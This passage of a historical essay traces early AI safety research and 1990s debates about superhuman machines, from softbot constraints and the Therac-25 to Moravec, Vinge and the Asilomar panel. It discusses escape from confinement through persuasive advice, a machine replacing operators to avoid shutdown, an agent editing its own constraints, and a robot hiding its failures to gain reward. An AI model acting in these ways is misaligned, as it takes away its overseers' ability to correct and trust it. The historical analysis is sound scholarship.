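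The paper also does not discuss an agent that resists correction. The softbot has no plans about its own future, and its owner can change the constraints before giving the next order. If the softbot could edit the file that held its constraints, the formal definitions would not protect that file unless someone had written a constraint about it. The omission was reasonable in 1994, when the practical danger was that a softbot would delete a user's files, such as a thesis. Etzioni did not later come to see superintelligence as an urgent threat, and in 2016 he publicly argued against that view.

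*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) examined in two parts what the laws implied for information technology. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded directly to the call to arms.

### Expert systems in hospitals and factories

Concern about expert systems had started earlier, because lives could depend on the advice some of them gave. Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, wrote that for many systems the important question was "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. Good advice from Mycin on most blood infections, for example, would not have helped a patient with cholera. A one-day seminar in Copenhagen that same year covered the safety and risks of expert systems, and Erik Hollnagel edited the resulting book, *The Reliability of Expert Systems* (1989).

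In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial in the Knowledge Engineering Review, John Fox (1990) mentioned a BBC programme on the dangers of such systems. He also cited calls to restrict the use of unsupervised systems where safety was at stake, including a 1989 report from a group chaired by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Fox, who worked on medical decision-making at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, worried about catastrophic errors and thought it would be even worse if nobody could find the cause.

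Fox blamed the field's priorities, saying that researchers had studied how a program should draw conclusions but had paid too little attention to how it should choose what to do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the flooded car has water in its electrics, that a mechanic's check costs £20, and that connecting a charger to wet electrics does £1,000 of damage. The electrics are probably dry, but connecting the charger without a check costs £50 on average (5% of £1,000), so it is better to pay for the check. A program that acts on its most probable conclusion would wrongly skip the check, even if its probabilities were perfect.

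Imitating a specialist does not solve the problem either. Fox pointed to decades of psychological research on the errors experts make, especially in judging probabilities. He also thought experts had strengths that formal decision theory did not capture. They know what is relevant, when to make an exception to a rule and which decisions to leave alone. A safe program would need some of these strengths, including the ability to change the goals of a decision as circumstances changed.

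The program would also need to let people examine its goals, data, assumptions and methods. Fox wrote that a skilled supervisor should be able to override it "where it is practical and appropriate". These requirements conflict to some extent. A program that can change its own goals is more useful in an emergency, but its supervisor then has more to follow and less time to do so. Fox had good reason to want a supervisor, since he did not think a clever combination of logic and probability was enough for fully autonomous decisions.

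Robertson also stressed the human operator in a 1997 guest editorial for the same journal. He thought occasional mistakes might be acceptable in a program that supported operators but did not replace them, so whether a program was a safety problem depended on where people used it.

Fox continued this work with Subrata Das in the book *Safe and Sound* (2000), which presents PROforma, a language based on formal logic for specifying medical software. Fox and Das wanted some guarantee of quality because their programs were meant for the care of real patients. Logic can guarantee that a recommendation follows from the medical knowledge in the program, but not that the knowledge is true or complete. In a 2001 notice to other researchers, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox described safety as a critical research issue for AI.

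### The Therac-25 accidents

Engineers who studied software safety did not much care whether a program was intelligent. Their best-known case was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that was not an AI system. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, writes that it gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of them died. According to Feitelson's lecture slides, only 11 of the machines had been installed, and the accidents resulted from race conditions in how the software read the operator's typing. In a race condition, the result depends on which part of a program happens to act first. If an operator corrects an entry at the wrong moment, one part of the program may use the old entry and another part the new one.

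Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, thought it misleading to blame the accidents on a software error alone. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error that caused some of the Therac-25's overdoses, but its hardware interlocks (physical safeguards) limited the consequences. They concluded that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use the software, not of the software itself. They expected that in any complex program "there will always be another bug", and fixing errors one by one had not made the Therac-25 safe.

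Some of the danger came from features meant to help operators. To make the machine quicker to use, the designers let operators correct a mistake without retyping the whole prescription. A later change let them confirm an entry by pressing a single key. Both features removed a chance to notice something wrong. The manufacturer responded slowly to the accidents, and it was users who found the problems and forced it to act. Leveson and Turner quoted a Canadian hospital physicist's 1987 proposal for an independent panel to analyse the safety of each new type of machine before hospitals used it.

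Nancy Leveson worked in the same university department as Weld and Etzioni, who cited her earlier work and asked how the safety of agents related to the safety of software in general. Her approach suggests that the softbot's owner, besides relying on the planner's constraints, could have a separate machine copy the disk every night and keep the copies where the softbot could not alter them. If the softbot then emptied paper.tex, most of the owner's work would survive, even though nobody had foreseen that trick. This protection requires fewer correct guesses about what the agent will do, but it still depends on the agent being unable to reach the backup.

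### Agents that learn

Weld and Etzioni's planner checked its plans against a fixed description of its actions, but an agent that learns can change its behaviour after its designers have checked it. Diana Gordon, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up Weld and Etzioni's call to arms for learning agents in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). She thought Asimov's law was too general to implement and that researchers had to turn it into testable properties, such as "Never delete a user's file". Her earlier paper on the same idea, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998), took its title from three kinds of fighting machine in science fiction.

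Gordon's examples of possible harm were more ordinary. An antivirus program that evolves better ways to fight viruses might start to behave like a virus. She also described a chain of failures in 1991, when the telephone company AT&T put its own generators on the New York power grid to relieve a shortage. This overloaded the local supply and cut off AT&T's own power. Its regional network failed, the breakdown spread, and air travel stopped across the country. People made that change by hand, but she expected software agents to make more such changes in future.

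She illustrated her method with an imaginary mission to another planet. One rover collects samples far from the landing site, a second carries them back, and a lander receives them and transmits data to Earth. Each machine's plan consists of a few states, such as "collecting" or "transmitting", with rules for moving between them. The designers want to guarantee two properties:

- The second rover never delivers samples while the lander is transmitting.
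- After the first rover delivers samples, the lander eventually receives some.

They combine the three plans and use *model checking*, in which a program searches every state the combined plan can reach for a way to break a property. If it finds one, they repair the plan before the mission. The machines may learn and change their plans once they are in use. When that happens, the machine with the most computing power checks the combined plan again. If a property fails, the check produces an example of the failure to guide the repair.

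The search can take too long in an emergency. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, which gives only 12 combinations, but ten machines with three states each would have 59,049, and each extra machine would triple the number. Gordon therefore looked for kinds of learning that never need a second check. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander might learn to stop using it. Removing an action can only reduce what the machines might do, so if none of the old possibilities broke a property, none of the remaining ones will.

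A change that allows the lander to transmit in a new state could break the first property, so the machines need to check it. For changes that could do harm, Gordon designed methods that recheck only the affected parts of the plan. In her tests, one method ran up to half a billion times faster than a complete check.

This was an advance on the fixed planner, but the guarantee covers only the properties that people have written down, and it applies only to a simplified model of the machines. It does not cover a case where a wheel sinks into the sand and an action no longer has its expected effect. Gordon's agents change their plans but not the properties or the program that checks them, so she did not need to consider an agent that learns to pass the check without becoming safe.

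### What the main textbook said about success

Students could find a broader discussion of risk in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. About 1,200 universities used the book by 2013, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superhuman machines. Comparing the book's editions gives some idea of when such risks became a normal subject for an introductory course.

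The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, ended with a short section called "What If We Do Succeed?". In it, they cited a David Lodge novel in which a character asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if they were right, and none of them seems to have considered it. They suggested that asking AI researchers a similar question could cause similar confusion. Russell and Norvig had noticed this gap at about the time that Weld and Etzioni issued their call to arms, though they gave it only a small part of a book of more than 900 pages.

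The second edition, in 2003, included a section on the ethics and risks of AI. The last risk on its list was that success might mean the end of the human race. According to the blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, the third edition, in 2009, devoted three and a half pages to this risk and one or two paragraphs to each of the other five, which include unemployment and loss of accountability.

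In those pages, Russell and Norvig asked whether AI is more dangerous than ordinary software and gave three possible reasons. A system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack. It may have the wrong objective. For example, a machine told to minimize human suffering might kill everyone, since people will always find some way to suffer. Finally, a system may develop through learning into something its designers did not intend. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious danger and unique to AI.

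In the 1980s, critics of military computing had made much the same point as the missile example, and Gordon had studied a limited form of the danger from learning. Russell and Norvig went further than she did by connecting learning with Good's intelligence explosion, and they quoted his 1965 argument in full. They also drew on 2008 work on designing machines that stay friendly to people as they change. One difficulty is that fixed values may become outdated, but a machine that revises its values might revise them badly. It might read that people think it moral to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people. Russell and Norvig concluded that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

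The fourth edition, published in 2020, makes a more basic change by no longer assuming that an AI system knows the right objective. Earlier editions had defined the aim of AI as building systems that pursue an objective supplied by their designers. The first chapter now introduces the problem of matching a machine's objectives to human ones, so a question from the closing pages of the 1995 edition has become part of how the book defines the field.

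The safety research of the 1990s did not require such a change. Weld and Etzioni, Fox, Leveson and Gordon all wrote about systems whose abilities their designers could describe and harms that somebody could name. They could also expect people to correct a system after it failed. The softbot's owner could add a constraint, Fox's supervisor could override the program, and the hospitals could stop using the Therac-25. As long as people keep that power and the first mistake does not do too much harm, they do not need a perfect specification at the start. Good and Minsky had written about machines that might take that power away, but the safety researchers could set this possibility aside because none of their systems could do it.

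## Who wrote about superhuman machines in the 1990s, and how AI researchers answered

In the 1990s, a few people wrote about machines that could take power away from humans. Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky were well-known AI researchers, but most of the others were mathematicians, philosophers, economists or science-fiction writers. They published in popular books, on mailing lists and in small online journals, where they were less likely to be asked for measured results. Some looked forward to superhuman machines and others dreaded them, but they agreed more about when the machines would arrive, partly because many of them relied on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

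### Moravec's calculation

Moravec ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. He thought progress depended mainly on how much computing power researchers had, and his forecast did not rely on expert systems. He listed them among the fads of the 1980s, along with neural networks and fuzzy logic. In his view, each had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

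In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, which detects edges and motion at about a million points roughly ten times a second. Based on robot-vision programs that do something similar, he estimated that each point takes about 100 calculations each time, so a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion calculations a second.

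The average computer of 1991 fell short of that by a factor of a million. Moravec observed that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is a doubling about every two years. If computing power doubles every $d$ years, the time needed to close a gap of size $G$ is

$$t = d \log_2 G.$$

With $d = 2$ and $G = 1{,}000{,}000$, this gives about 40 years, so the average computer would match the brain around 2031.

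If power is proportional to price, a $10 million machine is 10,000 times as powerful as a $1,000 one, a gain equal to about 27 years of hardware progress. In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that supercomputers costing $10 million would reach the necessary power before 2010, and that personal computers costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, pointed out that by the early 2000s several machines could do more than ten trillion operations a second. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines was available for work on robots, so they did not test whether such hardware was enough for human-level AI.

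Moravec had begun with much earlier dates, but they depended on spending that never came:

| Date of estimate | Calculations per second to match a brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
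| 1998 | 100 trillion | By about 2030 for $1,000 |

Moravec's last estimate is higher because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina. But the date barely changed, because computing costs had started to fall faster.

Moravec's early dates came with conditions that readers could easily miss. The summary of his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* raised the prospect of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By November 1999 a subscriber to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits, had complained that Moravec's forecast had slipped by ten to thirty years since 1988. Atkins (1999) quoted the complaint in a reply to the list. The subscriber had compared the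 date for the hardware in *Mind Children* with a new date, 2040, for machines as intelligent as people. In 1991 Moravec had already placed such machines between 2030 and 2040, so this forecast had hardly moved. He gave a later date in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), where he wrote that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

### Robots as heirs

Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, in stages that loosely follow the evolution of animals. He predicted that the first general-purpose robots would appear between 2000 and 2010, with the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". A robot that banged its elbow on a kitchen cabinet while chopping beef would keep banging it until the owner moved the robot or the manufacturer fixed the program.

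Robots of the next decade would learn from experience. At each step, their programs would offer alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and score each by how desirable it was. A "pain" system would lower the scores of recent choices after a collision, and a "pleasure" system would raise them after a success, so a robot that kept hitting things with one hand would gradually switch to the other. In the 2020s, robots would practise in a simulated kitchen first. In the 2030s, engineers would add the reasoning programs that conventional AI researchers had perfected in the meantime, giving the robots most human abilities.

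Moravec thought that from about 2050, machines could run companies and do research without people. He imagined Earth as a nature preserve for humans while machines spread into the rest of the universe. He thought of the machines as children because they would carry on human culture, though not human genes. People who felt left behind, he suggested, could have a robot surgeon replace their brains with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time.

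Moravec knew that building intelligent machines was dangerous. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his book *Mind Children* as saying that they "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. But he thought people had "very little choice" about building them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would destroy any culture that had not become large and capable enough to deal with it.

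Most of the disasters he listed are rare, though. If people took an extra century to learn how to control their machines, the added risk from asteroids or the expansion of the sun would be tiny. His argument supports building the machines eventually, but it supports hurrying only if a danger such as the virus is close.

Moravec's view of the machines as humanity's heirs also depended on their inheriting human values. He expected them to share human goals because they would develop among people and learn from them. But if the kitchen robot got a pleasure signal whenever its owner said "good", it could learn to hide the plates it broke as well as to cook well. Moravec expected robots to develop "a volition and purposes of their own", and he gave no method for ensuring that people would like those purposes.

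### Vinge on confinement

Vernor Vinge, whose *True Names* had prompted Minsky's 1984 warning, taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In March 1993 he presented his best-known paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the prediction largely on the trend in hardware, citing Moravec.

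Vinge called the event the Singularity because he thought existing ideas about the future would stop working at that point. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. Superhuman minds would be much faster still, and they could work on designing their successors. Such minds might be computers, or they might come from large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

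K. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep such machines safe by locking them away or building rules into them, then checking their results before use. Vinge rejected both methods. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one hour for them is about 114 years for you. Vinge thought that over several years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

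A machine like this is dangerous if it wants to escape and its masters follow advice they cannot fully check. They could avoid relying on such advice by using the machine only for work that a simple program can verify, such as mathematical proofs. But they would lose its advice on medicine, business or war, which is probably why they built it. Good had warned of a similar difficulty in 1970. He said a machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots, so that nobody would switch it off.

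Vinge objected that rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. For example, Weld and Etzioni's softbot will not free disk space if doing so would destroy the only copy of a file, while a softbot without that rule frees the space every time. Many customers would still choose the safer one after losing a document or hearing about someone who had. But people can learn from such mistakes only if they survive them, and Vinge thought the mistakes could lead to human extinction. He also expected laws against superhuman machines to fail, because whoever broke them would gain an economic or military advantage.

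Vernor Vinge feared some outcomes more than extinction. He pointed to how people treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger machines, with a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be a safer route, but he wasn't sure. He argued that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

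Vinge also explained how he might be wrong. If the software or the brain was far more complicated than he assumed, designers would fail to automate their own work and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. He described a workshop on how to build a thinking machine, which Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's power. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate, that gap would take about 66 years to close.

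The workshop shows that people in the computer industry discussed human-level AI in the middle of the winter. Its host had a commercial reason to hope that AI mainly needed more powerful hardware. By 2005 Vinge presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios, the one he had "been peddling for a long time" (*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*).

### Writers who changed sides

Minsky had warned in 1984 that the slightest accident of design might lead self-improving machines to put their own goals first. He sounded much more cheerful ten years later in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), where he answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children", a phrase that follows Moravec. He expected people to replace their bodies and eventually their brains with better parts, and saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". New minds might think a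 million times faster than people, like Vinge's imagined prisoner, but Minsky presented this speed as an improvement that people could share.

In the 1994 article, he asked who should decide what the new minds would know and advised care with anything that can reproduce itself, including people, but he did not repeat his earlier warning. If people gradually become the machines, nobody has to control a separate superhuman machine. But engineers might well build a separate machine first, since they can experiment much more freely on a computer than on a living brain.

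Minsky tried out his ideas in informal polls. At least three quarters of his audiences seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. He worried that so many people were resigned to dying. He might have asked them instead whether they wanted machines to succeed them.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and then dominate them, much as people dominate other animals. In 1998 he had a chip implanted in his arm, and he later argued that people should merge with machines to avoid falling behind.

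When the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures in 2000, the AI researcher Simon Colton objected that Warwick was not a spokesman for the subject. It was reasonable to worry about who represented AI on television, but Colton's objection concerned Warwick's standing and did not address whether more intelligent machines would dominate people.

In the 1990s, Hugo de Garis was trying to build an artificial brain in Japan out of reprogrammable chips. He also predicted a war, with billions of deaths, between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Daniel Crevier ended his 1993 history of AI with several scenarios. In one, machines take control. In another, governments use them to watch their citizens, and in a third, people live happily with them.

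Good became more pessimistic. In 1965 he had written that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote in a 1998 biographical note that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

### The Extropians, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits it with hundreds of discussions containing ideas that Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, so historians who count only published papers miss part of what this small group thought. The list provides little evidence of what most AI researchers thought.

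In 1998 Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, organized a written symposium on Vinge's paper in the Extropians' online magazine. The contributors included Bostrom, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the science-fiction writer David Brin and Max More, who had helped found the Extropian movement. Hardly any of them worked in mainstream AI. Hanson doubted that smarter designers would necessarily bring faster progress, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first and each later one is harder. Max More thought that markets and institutions would slow the spread of even very good inventions. Both objections addressed the step in Good's argument that he had covered with the word "unquestionably".

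Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* the same year and argued that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the twenty-first century. He used Moravec's figure of about 100 trillion operations a second as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. His upper estimate, based on the number of signals passing between neurons, was 1,000 times higher. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The higher estimate delayed the date by less than twenty years, which helps explain why people with different theories of the brain made similar forecasts.

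Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer in his teens, was less cautious. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* he supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AI programs running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

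$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Solomonoff had derived infinite growth from a similar argument in 1985, and his conclusion has the same weakness. If each doubling needs a new chip factory that takes a year to build, ten doublings take at least ten years.

At first Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with help from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build advanced AI. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes Yudkowsky's default scenario, in which the first AI able to improve itself beyond human ability would have nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky thought people could control the result by designing a "Friendly AI" that would keep refining its idea of what was good for humanity.

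The institute later stopped trying to speed up AI and focused on making it safe, although the date of the change is unclear. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. His change of mind therefore came after the worst of the winter, and it concerned how hard it is to make a powerful machine friendly.

### How reviewers received *Mind Children*

John McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser at Stanford, seems to have refereed the book for Harvard. A letter in his computer files, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), recommended publication because the book would "stretch many people's imaginations". The surviving copy is unsigned, but assuming McCarthy wrote it, he asked for fuller references, corrected the spelling of "von Neumann" and wanted Moravec to be more frank about his wishful thinking. In his notes he called the extrapolations of computing power "rather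 dull, though not inaccurate". He did not say whether machines would replace people or whether that would be bad.

McCarthy had a reason to find the extrapolations dull. According to Moravec, he believed that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If so, even an accurate chart of computing power would not help anyone predict when such AI would arrive. This is about as close as the reviews come to a first-hand explanation of why a leading researcher did not pursue Moravec's forecast. McCarthy held this view in the 1970s and the letter dates from 1986, before the collapse, so embarrassment over expert systems does not explain his position.

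Reviewers outside AI often treated the book as entertainment. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found "a lot of sci-fi fun and games" in it and told readers that "the robots won't take over", even though Moravec had written that machines would. According to Lingua Franca, the Washington Post's reviewer thought Harvard had never published a more "lurid" book.

One of the reviewers who took on the argument, quoted in *Hans Moravec's Book*, believed that thought was a form of information processing but complained that Moravec had barely defended the claim that robots would be conscious. Consciousness matters a great deal if robots are supposed to be our heirs, but less for the danger, since a machine could displace people whether or not it has experiences.

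In 1990 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose wrote in The New York Review of Books that anyone who accepts that thinking is just complicated computation seems compelled to accept the consequences, including machines that far surpass people in every ability. He therefore disputed that premise, arguing that if human brains do something no computer can do, faster computers may never match them. Few AI researchers agreed, and participants at the Thinking Machines workshop were not especially sympathetic to such arguments either.

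Moravec had trouble publishing a sequel, *Mind Age*. Tom Easton, book columnist for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, reviewed the manuscript, then shelved his review when Bantam cancelled the project. Leitl (1997) passed Easton's account on to the Extropians. Oxford University Press eventually published the updated argument as *Robot*.

### Whether hardware was the bottleneck

The most detailed replies to Moravec appeared in a journal that few AI researchers are likely to have read. In March 1998, Bostrom (1998) told the Extropians in *ANNOUNCEMENT* about the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism, which included an article by Moravec. Moravec (1998) claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He thought AI progress was slow from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers stayed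 at about the same power.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress in chess, image analysis and speech recognition might be misleading. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they expected them to require a lot of computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed to need more knowledge, which faster computers would not necessarily supply. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought. Unconscious skills, he said, needed both enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would help researchers acquire those terabytes any faster.

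He also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which human-level AI needs a million times the power of a standard workstation, computing costs halve every year, and 1,000 researchers have a workstation each. They would have enough power in about year 20. If the field fired half of them and doubled the computing power of the rest, they would have enough in year 19. If it kept only ten and gave each a machine 100 times as powerful as a workstation, they would have enough in year 14.

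Moravec did not think ten people could do the work in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that, if adding researchers caused no inefficiency, it would be best to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec had used hardware to estimate when human-level AI might become affordable, but as Hanson's reply helped show, the actual date also depends on how many experiments people have done by then and how many they still need.

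Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, counted signals between groups of neurons and got an estimate of the brain's computing power 100 times as high as Moravec's. In Moravec's example, with costs halving every year, this would add only about seven years. The Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch raised a more serious problem. He pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also emphasized the speed of its machines and "not much came out of it", and he argued that speed alone would not give a program common sense or a good way to represent time and space.

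Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, whereas he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. He argued that nobody should have expected human intelligence from such small machines, so their failures were little evidence about larger ones. He added that mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but could by then drive across the country. This is fair evidence that computing power helps with driving, but it leaves open whether it would also help with common sense.

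One commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would pay for a supercomputer to develop human-level AI, given that a little more money might then produce "super-minds". Moravec answered that the hundreds of millions of dollars needed were out of reach because "no one, outside a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" saw anything important coming from AI soon. He compared this with atomic physics before the Second World War. He was content to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". The commentators discussed hardware, neurons and funding at length, but hardly mentioned what superhuman machines might do to people.

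### Joy's essay and the Stanford symposium

The subject reached a larger audience around the end of the decade. In March 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* noted that three books on the subject had appeared within a few months, including Moravec's *Robot* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, was optimistic and expected people to merge with their machines.

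Bill Joy read the same forecasts and was horrified. He was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose workstations had helped drive Lisp machines off the market. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, he warned that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do enormous damage. Joy thought people should give up some lines of research, and pointed out that the United States had renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

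Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would defeat such a ban. Joy's example is a partial answer, since a country can sometimes decide that a weapon is not worth having. Intelligent machines are harder to renounce because they would be useful at every stage before they became dangerous. John Seely Brown of Xerox and the writer Paul Duguid replied that Joy had looked at technology in isolation, and that societies respond to new inventions with laws, customs and institutions. They were right that people are not passive, but Joy had written his essay to provoke such a response and doubted there would be time for it.

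On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought the two sides together at Stanford for a symposium called *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* The panel included Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, John Holland, who had developed genetic algorithms, and John Koza, who had extended them to evolve computer programs. Holland doubted that software would improve nearly as fast as hardware. His doubt deserved more weight than a list of failed predictions, because he had spent decades on methods that use computing power to find better solutions by trial and error, which is roughly how Moravec expected robots to become intelligent.

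## How the memory of the winter entered the dispute over AI risk, 2000–2026

After 2000, some researchers who remembered the winter thought that exaggerated claims for AI would lead to disappointment and another collapse in funding. Others thought the history of exaggeration was also a reason to dismiss warnings about superhuman machines. These views often appeared together, but a researcher can be right that hype damages the field and still be wrong to dismiss the warnings.

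### A new name for the original goal

By 2000, "artificial intelligence" usually meant programs for particular tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a February 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the dream of broadly superhuman machines vanished from textbooks after early predictions proved embarrassingly optimistic. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave AI the goals of making computers more useful and understanding what makes intelligence possible. In 1983, Elaine Rich chose a definition that avoided arguments about what "artificial" and "intelligence" mean.

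People who still wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities needed another term, and they settled on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Haigh credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with popularizing it. Ben Goertzel, another early user, co-edited the 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*.

A separate name made the goal easier to discuss, but it probably also made it easier for other researchers to see the people discussing it as a separate group. That group was somewhat unusual. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller later surveyed several groups about human-level AI, 64% of the delegates at an AGI conference replied, compared with 31% of everyone asked. The delegates also tended to give earlier dates for its arrival.

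### The Asilomar study

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked it to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the subject. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 paper urging work on safe software agents, and Andrew Ng, then known for his work on machine learning. David Waltz, who had made one of the few forecasts of human-level AI published in the 1970s and 1980s, also took part. Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not on the list.

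The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genetic material. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained why they thought AI was in a very different position. The biologists had been dealing urgently with sudden advances, during a moratorium on some of their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

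This was a fair description of AI in 2009, but slow past progress is weak evidence about the pace of later progress. Haigh writes that neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another during the 2010s.

One of the panel's three subgroups considered loss of control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on formal versions of Asimov's laws. Overall, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not explain those reasons in detail, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the panel's authority.

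The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and separate analyses of its possible forms. The panel took misuse of AI by criminals or hostile governments more seriously. It recommended research on malware that could learn about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such attacks. Most of the panel therefore accepted that researchers should prepare for some dangers before they appear.

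Five years later, Horvitz founded a century-long project at Stanford University to commission a report on AI every five years. His framing memo in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists 18 topics, including loss of control. He asked what might lead to a dangerous superintelligence and what research could make one less likely. He thought studies might also show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, and that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted".

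Horvitz also worried that fear of losing control might slow or stop important research, a concern that would have been familiar to anyone who had lived through the winter. He pointed out that people were already dying because hospitals were slow to adopt useful AI methods, and he expected such delays to keep mattering more than the concerns some people had raised about AI. The delays were real, but comparing their harm with that of a permanent loss of control requires an estimate of how likely that loss is, which he did not give.

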